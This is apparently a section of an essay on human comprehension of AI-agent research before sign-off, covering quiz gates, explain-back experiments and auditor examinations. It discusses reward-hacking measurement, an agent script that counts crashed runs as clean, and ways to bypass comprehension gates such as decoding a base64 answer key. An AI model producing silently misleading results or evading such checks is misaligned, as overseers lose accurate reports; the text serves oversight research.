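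On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. The company released a formal proof in Lean along with the written one (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which cost roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. The written proof is 166 pages long, and several mathematicians who looked at it called it virtually unreadable, though few of them think it is wrong.

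The theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Someone whose only job was to decide whether it was true could have relied on Lean's check and approved it without reading the 166 pages. Requiring them to understand the argument first would have delayed a correct result by weeks or longer.

Some developers apply similar reasoning to ordinary code, with AI reviewers in place of the proof checker. Bodkin and colleagues describe Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption; Cherny created the coding agent Claude Code. At the step where he places Anthropic, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive, and people step in only for exceptions. At the next step, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Michels and colleagues quote the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents on one codebase without stopping to read the code. In another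 case, three developers used about a hundred agents to review every proposed change, issue and commit, at a cost of $1.3 million in thirty days.

This position is more reasonable than it may sound. Most programmers couldn't reconstruct the compilers they use, but they trust them because compilers have a long record that many people have tested. The steady share of reverts that He and colleagues found is consistent with this view. If AI reviewers built up a good enough record, approvers could be justified in deferring to them too.

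Lin and colleagues reply that more capable AI makes failures rarer, so people get less practice at noticing and fixing them and are less prepared when a serious one occurs. This argument is somewhat persuasive for code and experiments, where someone has to deal with the rare failures, but much less so for a formal proof that a computer has already checked.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

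Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses what people meant. For example, in Lean's standard mathematics library, dividing by zero gives zero. Suppose someone formalises the claim "fewer than 5% of the completed runs involved reward hacking" as a division. If every run had crashed, the rate would be zero cases divided by zero completed runs, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the claim would have a correct proof even though there was no evidence of good behaviour.

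Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found related mismatches in real AI translations of mathematics into Lean. In one example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Hansen argues that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem checked in Lean is still proved, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct, so a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the 166-page written proof can't rely on it.

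Hansen also proves that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve. People may still be able to settle a particular case. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof, so an approver may need to understand a page or two of definitions instead of the whole argument.

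The same division applies to software. Bloomfield points out that even when someone has proved a program correct, people still have to decide whether the mathematical model fits the real system, how far to trust the tools, and what to do with the result.

Mathematicians wanted insight into the Navier–Stokes equations as well as a yes or no. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight would probably provide new tools for understanding complicated fluid flows, and might lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. The proof has not yet given them that insight. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

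How much an approver must understand depends on what the sign-off allows. They need to understand a theorem's statement to add it to a list of known results, but if they are approving a research programme that extends the method used in the proof, they or a colleague need to understand the proof.

### Experiments have no proof checker

An experiment's conclusion depends on facts about the world and on choices about how to count them. Someone could prove in Lean that the script in the invented example correctly divides the number of flagged runs by the number of runs started, but the 4% would be just as misleading.

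People who oversee agents often fail to find the evidence that would expose this kind of fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people as they supervised AI agents. They ran tests and looked at outputs, but these checks did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how well they detected defects varied a lot. More checking wouldn't necessarily have helped, because they needed to know which evidence mattered.

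A second AI could do some of this work. An agent that recalculated the rate from the raw logs might well notice that 250 runs had stopped early. But if it were given the same definition of a clean run, it could repeat the analysis perfectly and confirm the 4%. Approvers have more reason to trust agreement between two agents when the second agent decides for itself what to count.

An approver of an experiment most needs to understand directly how the raw observations lead to the main claim. They should know what the experiment compared, what counted as a case, which data dropped out, and what result would have changed the decision. They can usually take the software libraries, the computing cluster and the details of training on trust, provided that they can name a person or a test that justifies it. The approver in the example could have met this standard without reading most of the agent's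 code, but would have needed to find out how many runs had finished.

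## How do quizzes and explain-back gates work, and do they improve understanding?

Software developers have already built comprehension checks. Several free tools block a change to a codebase until a person has answered questions about it, and a research prototype makes programmers explain AI-written code before they can use it. These checks are meant for ordinary programming, but a laboratory could require the same steps before anyone signs off on research. It is less certain that the steps improve understanding, because the best evidence is a single experiment with 78 beginners.

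### From a submitted change to a blocked merge

Most of these tools run on GitHub, a site where developers store code and review each other's pull requests. A project can require certain automatic checks to succeed before anyone merges a pull request, and a quiz gate is one more such check. A typical gate works as follows:

1. Someone opens a pull request, or a reviewer approves one.
2. The tool sends the diff, which lists the added and removed lines, to a language model.
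3. The model writes questions about the diff, along with an answer key if the questions are multiple choice.
4. The person answers on a web page or in a comment.
5. The tool compares the answers with the key, or a model grades them.
6. If the answers are good enough, the check succeeds and the person can merge the change. Otherwise they have to try again.

Before coding agents existed, *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed generating questions about learners' own code. It noted that such questions can test learners, prompt them to explain the code to themselves, or do both.

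Current tools differ in who has to answer and how easily they can try again. *PR Quiz* (dkamm) describes a tool that quizzes the reviewer at the moment of approval. By default, it allows three attempts and ten minutes, and it skips pull requests with fewer than 100 changed lines. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* (IslandBytes) presents Commit Comprehension Gate, which gives a change's author three multiple-choice questions and requires three correct answers. *PR Guard* (Mohammad, 2025) instead has the change's author write an answer to each of three questions, and a language model judges whether the answers show understanding.

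| | PR Quiz | Commit Comprehension Gate | PR Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The reviewer who approves | The author of the change | The author of the change |
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Free text |
| What grades the answers | An answer key | An answer key | A language model |
| After a failure | Up to three attempts by default | Unlimited attempts at the same questions | The model gives its reasons |

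PR Quiz comes closest to a check on sign-off because it tests the person who approves the work. The distinction between approver and author matters less when a researcher asks an agent for work and then accepts it, because the researcher has as good a claim as anyone to be its author.

These tools suit people who want to test their own understanding, but they wouldn't stop someone determined to avoid the test. Commit Comprehension Gate hides its answer key in the comment that contains the questions. The key is in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, so anyone who opens the comment's raw text can decode it in seconds. The tool sphinx-ci lets a change through if its service is unavailable, according to its article *The Sphinx that makes you understand your own code*. *Quiz Gate* (nbbaier, 2026) instructs Claude to offer the user a quiz before a merge and to respect a refusal.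 Mohammad concedes that a developer can have another model write the answers, and says that PR Guard therefore depends heavily on the team's culture.

### A weak question and a strong one

In the invented reward-hacking example, a model could write either of these questions for the approver. The correct answer to both is B.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What was the reward-hacking rate with the training change? | How does the 4% treat a test run that crashed before finishing? |
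| A | 2% | It leaves the run out |
| B | 4% | It counts the run as clean |
| C | 8% | It counts the run as reward hacking |
| D | 12% | It uses a rerun in its place |

Anyone who has glanced at the summary can answer the weak question correctly. Worse, an approver who had found the crashed runs might choose 8%, the rate among completed runs, and be marked wrong.

The approver can't answer the strong question from the summary, because all four options are things a sensible script might do. They have to open the script or ask someone who has. Once they know that the script counts crashed runs as clean, they have a reason to find out how many runs crashed, but they could still answer correctly and sign off without checking.

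The model could also write the strong question without detecting that any run had crashed, because the answer depends only on the script. A question such as "How many of the 500 runs finished?" would be more direct. But a model that had detected the crashes, and so had a reason to ask this, could equally have reported them in the summary.

nbbaier's instructions aim at questions like the strong one. They tell Claude to ask about places where it departed from the plan or filled a gap in it, since the user didn't make those decisions personally. They also tell it to skip changes of under about 20 lines, on the grounds that quizzes about trivia wear down the habit. One of sphinx-ci's sample questions asks about a consequence: what happens to existing users if a change lowers the default number of retries from 3 to 0?

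Good wrong options for a quiz question are hard to write. An engineer at Mergify, who uses Claude to write quiz questions about an unfamiliar codebase, worried about them more than any other part. The engineer instructs Claude to take wrong options from neighbouring values in the code, or from what a related piece of code does in a different situation. Each question also starts from an existing automated test, preferably one that covers an unusual case. This is sensible because the test confirms the right answer without relying on Claude's reading of the code.

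Without a safeguard like that, the answer key can be wrong. If the key were wrong for 5% of questions, an approver who understood everything would fail a three-question quiz about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If the tool then repeated the same questions, the approver would have to work out which wrong answer to give in order to pass. Mohammad questions how well a model understands complex code and how well PR Guard would work for a change that affects distant parts of a large codebase.

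The diff alone is also not enough for a quiz about research. dkamm explains in *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request* that PR Quiz uses only the code changes and comments. dkamm expects that design documents and the rest of the codebase would improve the questions. In the reward-hacking example, the script is in the diff but the evidence of the crashes is in the logs. A quiz for people who approve experiments would also need the logs, the raw counts and the agent's report.

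### How far guessing goes

An approver who has a 50% chance of knowing each answer, and otherwise guesses at random among four options, gets a question right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If a quiz has three independent questions and the approver must answer all of them correctly, they pass with probability 0.625³, or about 24%. If they can take up to three quizzes with fresh questions each time, their chance of passing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.244)³, or about 57%.

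| Share of answers the approver knows | Passes one quiz | Passes at least one of three fresh quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Half | 24% | 57% |
| 90% | 79% | 99% |

With only one attempt at a quiz, someone who understands the work well enough to know 90% of the answers still fails about 21% of the time. Extra attempts nearly eliminate these failures, but they also allow more than half of the people who know only half the answers to pass.

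When a tool repeats the same questions and says only whether the person passed, someone who knows half the answers passes within three attempts about 48% of the time. If it marks each question separately, they can keep their correct answers and change the others, which raises the figure to about 67%. Commit Comprehension Gate allows unlimited attempts at the same three questions, so anyone can eventually pass by trying all 64 possible combinations of answers. With separate marking, nobody would need more than four attempts.

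A longer quiz with a more forgiving pass mark works better. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who knows half the answers passes 21% of the time, about as often as on the short quiz, while someone who knows 90% fails only 3% of the time. If the pass mark is nine, the first person passes 6% of the time and the second fails 17% of the time. The longer quiz requires more than three times as many questions for every sign-off.

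Real quizzes are probably easier to pass by guessing than these figures suggest. An approver who knows half the answers passes the three-question quiz 42% of the time, instead of 24%, if they can rule out two of the four options whenever they don't know the answer. Questions about one small change also tend to overlap. If all three depend on the same fact, an approver with an even chance of knowing it passes at least half the time.

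Free-text answers remove most of the guessing. If grading were perfect, which it never is, someone who knows half the answers would pass a quiz that requires three correct answers out of three 12.5% of the time. But someone who knows 90% would fail 27% of the time, because they could no longer guess the answers they don't know.

### Why explaining might help

An explain-back gate might improve understanding as well as measure it. People who explain material to themselves as they study tend to learn it better, a finding psychologists call the self-explanation effect. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists results from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. When researchers prompted learners with questions, the average gain was 0.56 standard deviations across 36 studies. When learners chose an explanation from a list, the gain was 0.24, which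 is not statistically significant. This suggests that explain-back gates improve understanding more than multiple-choice quizzes do, but only two studies used a list.

*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that self-explanation led to small to moderate gains on tests taken immediately afterward. Evidence that it reliably helps in classrooms was weaker.

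Part of the gain from explaining could come from the extra time it takes. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which the advantage disappeared when the comparison group spent the same total time solving more problems. If the same is true of sign-off, a laboratory might get the same benefit by having approvers spend longer with the work, though it would be harder to tell whether they had studied it.

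Someone can also explain the wrong thing well. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) assesses programmers' accounts of how they worked separately from their explanations of the solution, and compares those explanations with the submitted code. In the reward-hacking example, an approver could describe the whole project fluently, from the training change to the two sets of runs, and still be wrong about what the script counts. A grader given only the agent's summary and the approver's explanation could not detect the error.

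### The explain-back experiment

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an explain-back gate on 78 novices in the United States: 53 undergraduates in computer science or related subjects and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the web framework they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned them to three groups of 26, balancing students and bootcamp graduates. One group worked without AI, one had unrestricted AI, and one had the same AI with the gate.

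All participants had 90 minutes to build a web application in which students choose courses and get a warning if two clash. Both AI groups used Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor. For the gate group, a plugin called VibeCheck detected insertions of at least two lines or 50 characters, which it treated as AI-written. It then blocked the code and prompted the participant to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled "state updates", which are changes to the data the application tracks.

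A second model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan chose a model from a different company to reduce the risk that the grader would favour its own style of code. The rubric comes from the SOLO taxonomy, which educators use to classify how well a student connects ideas. The right-hand column shows invented answers at each level for the script in the reward-hacking example.

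| Score | What the explanation does | An answer about the counting script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code or misses the point | "It calculates the reward-hacking rate." |
| 2 | Names one relevant feature | "It searches every log for a flag." |
| 3 | Explains how the parts work together | "It divides the flagged logs by the runs started, so every log without a flag lowers the rate." |
| 4 | Begins to deal with unusual cases or limitations | "A run that crashed early might have no flag, but I don't know what happens then." |
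| 5 | Deals with unusual cases and applies the idea elsewhere | "Crashed runs count as clean, so the rate is a minimum. Any count that treats missing data as good news has this problem." |

The pass mark was 3. If a participant scored lower, the model replied with two or three guiding questions that didn't give away the answer, and the participant had to try again. That pass mark seems reasonable for a beginner's web application, but in the reward-hacking example the fault doesn't come up until level 4.

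The 26 people in the gate group reached the gate 172 times, an average of 6.6 times each. They needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass it, and most often two. In 62% of rejected attempts, they repeated variable names or the AI's wording without explaining any cause and effect.

After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI for everyone and planted a fault in each participant's application. The code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment or undid the enrolment if it failed, so a course would appear on a student's list and then vanish when the student refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand.

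| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 automated tests of the application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the planted fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups built applications of about the same quality (p = 0.64), but the gate group's repair rate was 38 percentage points higher, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 14 to 63 points. The gate very probably helped these participants with this repair, though the true benefit could be modest or very large. The 8-point gap between the gate group and the group without AI could easily be due to chance. Ten people in the gate group passed every gate with their explanations but then could not make the repair, which suggests that the gates can pass people who don't understand the code well enough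 to fix it.

The chi-square of 13.8 that Sankaranarayanan prints for the three repair rates appears to be wrong, because the counts give about 12.7. The corrected p-value is about 0.002 instead of 0.001, which does not change the conclusion.

The paper's repair rates are easier to interpret than its measure of "epistemic debt," which deserves less weight. Sankaranarayanan defines epistemic debt as a group's average test score minus its repair rate, which comes to 69.3 points with unrestricted AI and 27.6 with the gate. This difference has no clear meaning because the test score measures how much of an application works, while the repair rate is a share of people.

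### What the gate cost, and what people thought of it

The gate group took 16.4 minutes longer to build the application than the group with unrestricted AI, or about a third longer. Sankaranarayanan puts the added time at 14.2 minutes, the median time participants spent in the gate itself, which is roughly two minutes per encounter. The gate group still finished about 24 minutes sooner than the group without AI, which used almost all of its 90 minutes and met only 42% of the requirements.

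Most of the gate group disliked the gate at first, and 72% described it as "annoying" or "an obstacle" in a survey after the session. But 64% of those who repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they had known where to look. (The gate group had 26 people, of whom 16 repaired the fault. Neither percentage gives a whole number of people, so some participants may not have answered.) One participant had planned to click "Apply" and move on, but the gate made them realise they didn't know why the application's data was changing.

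Among people who had unrestricted AI and no gate, the six who repaired the fault had asked the AI for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the twenty who failed. Asking for explanations may not have caused their success, and the same caveat applies to the similar habits in Shen and Tamkin's study.

### What else could explain the gain

The gate's question was unusually close to the planted fault. Participants had to explain how the code handled state updates, and the fault was a failure to keep the application's data in step with the database. Sankaranarayanan's example of a level 3 explanation even mentions that the code waits for the database before it updates the list of courses, which is almost exactly what the planted fault removed. Participants who had written something like that an hour earlier knew where to look. The experiment is therefore good evidence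 that explaining a mechanism helps people repair it. It is much weaker evidence about faults in parts of the work that the gate's question doesn't cover, and people who set up research gates don't know in advance where the fault will be.

The gate combined a delay, a written explanation, and some tutoring through guiding questions when the explanation fell short. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay may have contributed to the gain. A fourth group that had to wait two minutes before each insertion, with the code on the screen and nothing to write, would have helped separate the effect of the delay from the effects of explaining and tutoring.

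An expert in learning design helped calibrate the grader, but outsiders would find it difficult to check the grading because the plugin stored only the length and score of each explanation, not its text. Chen and colleagues tested a model grader, GPT-5.1, on 160 short explanations of calculus problems. Its agreement with the consensus of two human graders was 0.78 (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.70 between the two humans. That is encouraging, but the right account of a new experiment may not be well known, as the answers to calculus problems are.

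The comparison with the group without AI is less reliable than the main result. Sankaranarayanan confirmed that everyone in the AI groups had a working enrolment feature before the planted fault broke it, but mentions no such check for the group without AI. The group without AI had also built less, so they had less code to search.

The result is also limited because the participants were beginners who worked on one task in one two-hour session, and the repair came right after the building.

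### What other trials found

There seems to be no published replication of Sankaranarayanan's study, and no trial of an explain-back gate on experienced programmers or researchers. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) supports the finding that unrestricted AI does harm, but it did not test a gate. Immediately after the task, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, 4% of the students who had worked without AI could not recall any line, compared with 41% of those who had used it.

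The closest earlier work found no clear benefit. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of making students engage with AI-written code before using it. In one, which was very similar to an explain-back gate, students answered three to five short-answer questions about parts of the code. A model scored their answers and revealed the correct one after three attempts. The 82 students in the study then wrote programs on their own that used the same ideas.

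None of the seven techniques produced a statistically significant gain over showing students the code with an explanation. Students who answered questions about each step before seeing its code did best, averaging 58.3%, compared with 31.5% for those who were just shown the code and explanation (p = 0.058, against a threshold of 0.007 because of the many comparisons). With only ten or eleven students per group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Kazemitabaar and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 153 students.

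In their second trial, 42 students used two improved techniques and the plain version in turn. In one technique, the students predicted the values of variables and then explained what the code was for. They averaged 64.3% on later tasks after using it and 57.6% after the plain version, but the differences among the three conditions were not significant (p = 0.15). This technique took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 8 for the plain version.

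The trials measured different things, which could explain why these results seem to conflict with Sankaranarayanan's large gain. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether students could apply what they had learned to new programs, while Sankaranarayanan tested whether people could repair code they had just explained. Sankaranarayanan's measure is more relevant to sign-off, which concerns a particular piece of work. Together, the findings suggest that a gate may teach people about the work they are reviewing without making them much better at the next piece.

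The earlier trial also offers a little evidence that delay alone is not enough. One group had to type over every line of the AI's code. They saw explanations on the screen but didn't have to explain anything themselves. They took about 17 minutes, compared with 10 for the plain version, yet Kazemitabaar and colleagues place the technique among those with lower performance. One student called it "extremely annoying". The evidence is limited because the group had only ten students.

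One student who had to answer questions about selected lines of code said that the questions helped with "just little bits" of the code and not the code as a whole. An approver could likewise explain separate parts of an analysis correctly without understanding how the raw logs lead to the conclusion. Asking approvers to explain how the data lead to the main claim would avoid this better than asking about individual lines.

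Chen and colleagues ran the fairest comparison between explaining and other uses of the same time. They gave 92 adults an hour of calculus practice. One group only solved problems, one also chose an explanation from a list after each problem, and one wrote explanations that a model graded. The three groups did about equally well on the final test, although the group that wrote explanations had solved substantially fewer problems.

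Writing explanations helped most clearly with problems that did not contain enough information for an answer. On these problems, the group that wrote explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher for their explanations than the group that only solved problems (p = 0.03), but they were not significantly better at choosing "not enough information" from a list of options. This is one positive result among several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would be valuable for sign-off, because approvers need to recognise when the data are not enough to answer a question, as with the crashed runs in the reward-hacking example.

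### Other kinds of friction, and the missing trial with experts

In the largest trial with working adults, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 knowledge workers wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half of them had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better first briefs than the others, and still did better on the second brief without the extra steps. They also seemed to remember the topics better three days later, but they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding.

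Participants' dislike of VibeCheck is therefore weak evidence against it, since people can rate a useful step poorly. The trial also suggests that approvers might understand an experiment better if they had to write down what it should compare and count before the agent started. They might then notice if the agent's script counted something else. But remembering a topic is a much lower standard than judging the work, and Kewenig and colleagues did not test whether people could find errors in their briefs.

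A laboratory could also try giving feedback without blocking anything. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. Participants who saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning asked for complete answers less often and did better on the test. The odds ratio was 1.51, which would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 60%. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect. Such feedback takes less effort than a gate and is probably less annoying, but it gives a laboratory no evidence that a particular approver understood a particular result. Learning fractions is also very different from checking an experiment.

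Expecting a test may also change behaviour. Oertel and colleagues kept their error-finding test secret because people who expected questions about the code might have studied it unusually closely. That closer study would be useful in a laboratory, where approvers who know that a gate is coming may read the logs before they reach it. The gate would then do some good even with mediocre questions. None of these trials measured that effect.

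Experts may respond differently from beginners. Sankaranarayanan cites research on the "expertise reversal effect", in which support that helps novices becomes useless or even harmful as people gain skill, and warns that the gate might only burden experienced developers. But an expert on reward hacking is still new to a script that an agent has just written. Questions about general principles would probably waste that person's time, while questions about how the script handles a crashed run might not. A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning approvers to explain a result, spend the same amount of time reading it, or sign as usual, and then giving them all the same planted fault to find.

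## How would an oral examination by independent auditors work?

Automated gates mostly use questions set in advance. A human examiner can notice that something is missing from an answer and ask about it. Bodkin and colleagues want comprehension audits to use this advantage. If the people responsible for a piece of research couldn't show the auditors that they had understood it, the laboratory would have to hold back every release that depended on the research.

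### What the auditors examine, and whom

Each audit covers one "contribution", a unit of research work that a person or team is accountable for and that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs. Examples include a completed experiment with its conclusion and a change to a training recipe. A contribution can be any size, even hundreds of saved code changes across many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. In the reward-hacking example, the contribution would be the whole comparison and the recommendation based on it, including the script that the agent wrote.

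The auditors question the team as a group, because no single member can answer for everything. Every key aspect must have at least one responsible person who understands it. This standard is realistic, but it has two weaknesses. A contribution could pass even if the person who signed it off understood very little, as long as a teammate understood the rest. And one researcher might know that the script counts unflagged runs as clean while another knows that half the runs crashed, without either realizing that crashed runs may have been counted as clean. To find that problem, an auditor would need to ask a question that requires both facts.

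Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of required understanding:

| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team did the research |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited, no more than the industry generally knows | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour |

These priorities are questionable for research sign-off, because the audit requires only familiarity with the step from the raw observations to the main claim, which matters most to an approver. The stricter standard would still cover the crashed runs, because how a script counts them is software behaviour, but it would not cover mistakes in reasoning from the results.

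### One audit from start to finish

The process has six stages:

1. New auditors learn the laboratory's systems and methods, much as new technical staff do.
2. They monitor research as it happens, with access to code, plans and records of computing use.
3. They choose contributions to audit, within a fixed budget.
4. They conduct each audit and grade it.
5. The laboratory appeals or fixes what the auditors found.
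6. The auditors and a review board look for trends across audits and improve the rubric.

While monitoring, the auditors look for signs that researchers are paying less attention, such as vague instructions to agents, little time spent inspecting the agents' output, or fewer review comments. They can choose which contributions to examine based on these signs, or on importance or novelty. They should also pick some at random, since otherwise a rising failure rate might only mean that the auditors had become better at choosing weak teams.

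The team doesn't know when the auditors start preparing. The auditors read the experiment's design, code, results and decision records, and any auditor who worked on the contribution or supervised it has to withdraw. They may use AI to learn about the work, but must understand it well enough to lead the meeting themselves. If the records already show close human involvement, or the risk is low, they may skip the meeting and write a short screening report instead, and nobody can fail on the basis of that report. They can't skip the meeting if they picked the contribution at random.

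The team learns about the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting. The laboratory proposes who should attend. The auditors check those names against the record of who did the work and can require others to come. The meeting must take place soon enough to prevent cramming, but Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that allows.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Participants may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the contribution, because the audit tests what they understood when they accepted it. The auditors ask open questions, restate the answers to check that they have understood them, and then ask follow-up questions. They make allowances for anxiety, disability and language.

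If a researcher can't explain in June an experiment they approved in March, auditors may struggle to tell whether the researcher has forgotten the details or never understood them. Auditors can look for evidence in documents from the time, and they count missing documentation against the team. This could produce false holds for people who understood their work but kept poor notes.

The auditors then grade five topics:

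| Topic | What a passing team can do |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Describe the main components and datasets, and justify important decisions |
| Software behaviour | Explain how the code works, including unusual cases, and how the result differs from what they specified |
| Process | Explain why they changed course and how they handled unexpected results |
| Key findings | Say what they found and how they derived it |
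| Analysis of results | Name the known anomalies, and reason about limitations that the auditors raise |

A single critical gap is enough to fail the whole contribution. Under the rubric, a software team fails if it has significant gaps in explaining "any edge cases". Auditors who took this literally could fail almost any team with a large codebase, so the result depends heavily on which cases they judge to matter.

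The participants see a draft of the report and can request corrections. If they or their managers still disagree with the final version, they can appeal to the review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board usually meets both sides. It can order a new audit, but should rely mainly on the original meeting, because the team would have more time to prepare for a second one.

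### What each result sets in motion

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, and any recommendations are optional |
| Conditional pass | The responsible manager gets a deadline to fix the gap, and the auditors check only that gap in a follow-up |
| Failure | The laboratory pauses the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, and an executive takes responsibility for fixing the problem |
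| Unable to assess | The same restrictions apply as after a failure, but only until the meeting takes place |

A team that expects to fail therefore gains nothing by delaying its examination. Restrictions also stay in force during an appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and has to undo the affected releases.

If a laboratory trained its next model with a new recipe and the researchers responsible for it then failed their audit, the laboratory might have to hold back the whole model. This risk gives researchers a strong reason to understand their work before they accept it, but it also gives managers a strong reason to pressure the auditors.

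### Two fictional audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable generated and they edited. The cases show how the rules should work but are not evidence that real auditors would apply the rules well.

In the first case, a five-person team has built a system that tries different training settings, scores the resulting models and sends the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team lead describes the system in detail and gives a good reason for combining accuracy, regression tests and a safety score into one number. An auditor asks what happens to a run that ends early, and the lead says the system excludes it. But when a colleague opens the code, they find that it fills in any missing score with the median of the completed runs.

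Suppose three completed runs have safety scores of 70, 80 and 90. A run that stopped before the safety test would receive an 80 and could win on its other scores. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened. The team passes on architecture but fails on software behaviour, so the contribution fails. To have the restriction lifted, the team has to find out whether the system ever promoted an unfinished run, correct the scoring and show that they now understand it.

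The fault closely resembles the crashed runs in the reward-hacking example, and an auditor found it with one follow-up question. Bodkin and colleagues use the case to show that good metrics can't prove comprehension, since reviewers had looked at every pull request. But the auditors chose this team because its output had tripled while review comments per line had fallen, so one warning sign did work.

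The second case concerns a three-person team's evaluation report on a model that is about to be released. The auditors notice that an engineer reran one set of tests after the first run showed a six-point swing on a reasoning benchmark. The engineer had thought of three possible causes: a bug in the data loading order, competition for resources on a shared cluster, or ordinary variation between runs. The engineer did the second run with a new random seed on a reserved machine, got normal results and reported those. Finding the cause would have taken about two days, and the report was due that week.

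An auditor asks the engineer to justify leaving out the first run, and the engineer admits they can't. The engineer also finds that they never entered the anomaly in the bug tracker. The team still passes, with recommendations to analyse errors more rigorously and track unresolved problems better.

### Not understanding, or judging badly?

Bodkin and colleagues treat the first case as a failure of understanding and the second as an error of scientific judgement, which the audit doesn't penalise. They argue that if auditors failed teams for every shortcoming, a failure would no longer indicate a loss of understanding, and people would have more reason to hide problems. The second argument is persuasive, since an engineer who knew that an honest "I can't" would block a release might well bluff.

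The distinction works for facts about what a team built. The lead said that the system excluded unfinished runs, and it didn't.

It works less well for reasoning from evidence, because judging evidence is part of understanding it. The engineer changed the seed and the machine at the same time, so a normal second result was consistent with any of the three causes. The engineer also wrongly told the auditors that the reported numbers didn't depend on the cause. Leaving out the first run would be reasonable if another job on the cluster had disrupted it, but if the swing was ordinary variation, both runs count, and averaging them would move the reported score by about three points.

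Bodkin and colleagues write that the engineer understands this error "when probed", but in the fictional exchange the engineer only admits to having no justification. The engineer would probably fail Barrett and colleagues' standard, under which a decision-maker must trace how the claims follow from the evidence. The rubric is also uneven, because a team fails if it can't justify an important design decision but can pass if it can't justify leaving out a result.

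The auditor might have settled the matter by also asking what the second run would have looked like under each of the three causes. An answer of "probably normal under all of them" would show that the engineer understood the problem but made a poor decision under a deadline, while being unable to answer would show that the engineer didn't understand the analysis.

Even if the pass is right, the people deciding on the release might never hear about the first run, because the recommendations concern the team's future habits and nothing requires anyone to correct the report. A laboratory would need a separate rule that errors found during an audit be reported to everyone who relies on the result.

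### Nuclear operators and doctoral candidates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long examined the people who run power reactors. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) requires applicants to take a written examination and an operating test, in which they carry out specific tasks and respond to events in a simulator.

The operating test grades what people do as well as what they know. According to the NRC, an applicant who makes one serious error in the simulator, called a critical performance deficiency, loses three points, and an applicant who makes more than one fails the simulator test. If an error would have had serious safety consequences, the examiner can recommend failing the applicant on the whole operating test. An operator who explains the plant perfectly can therefore still be refused a licence for making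 dangerous mistakes. The engineer in the fictional audit was in a roughly similar position and passed.

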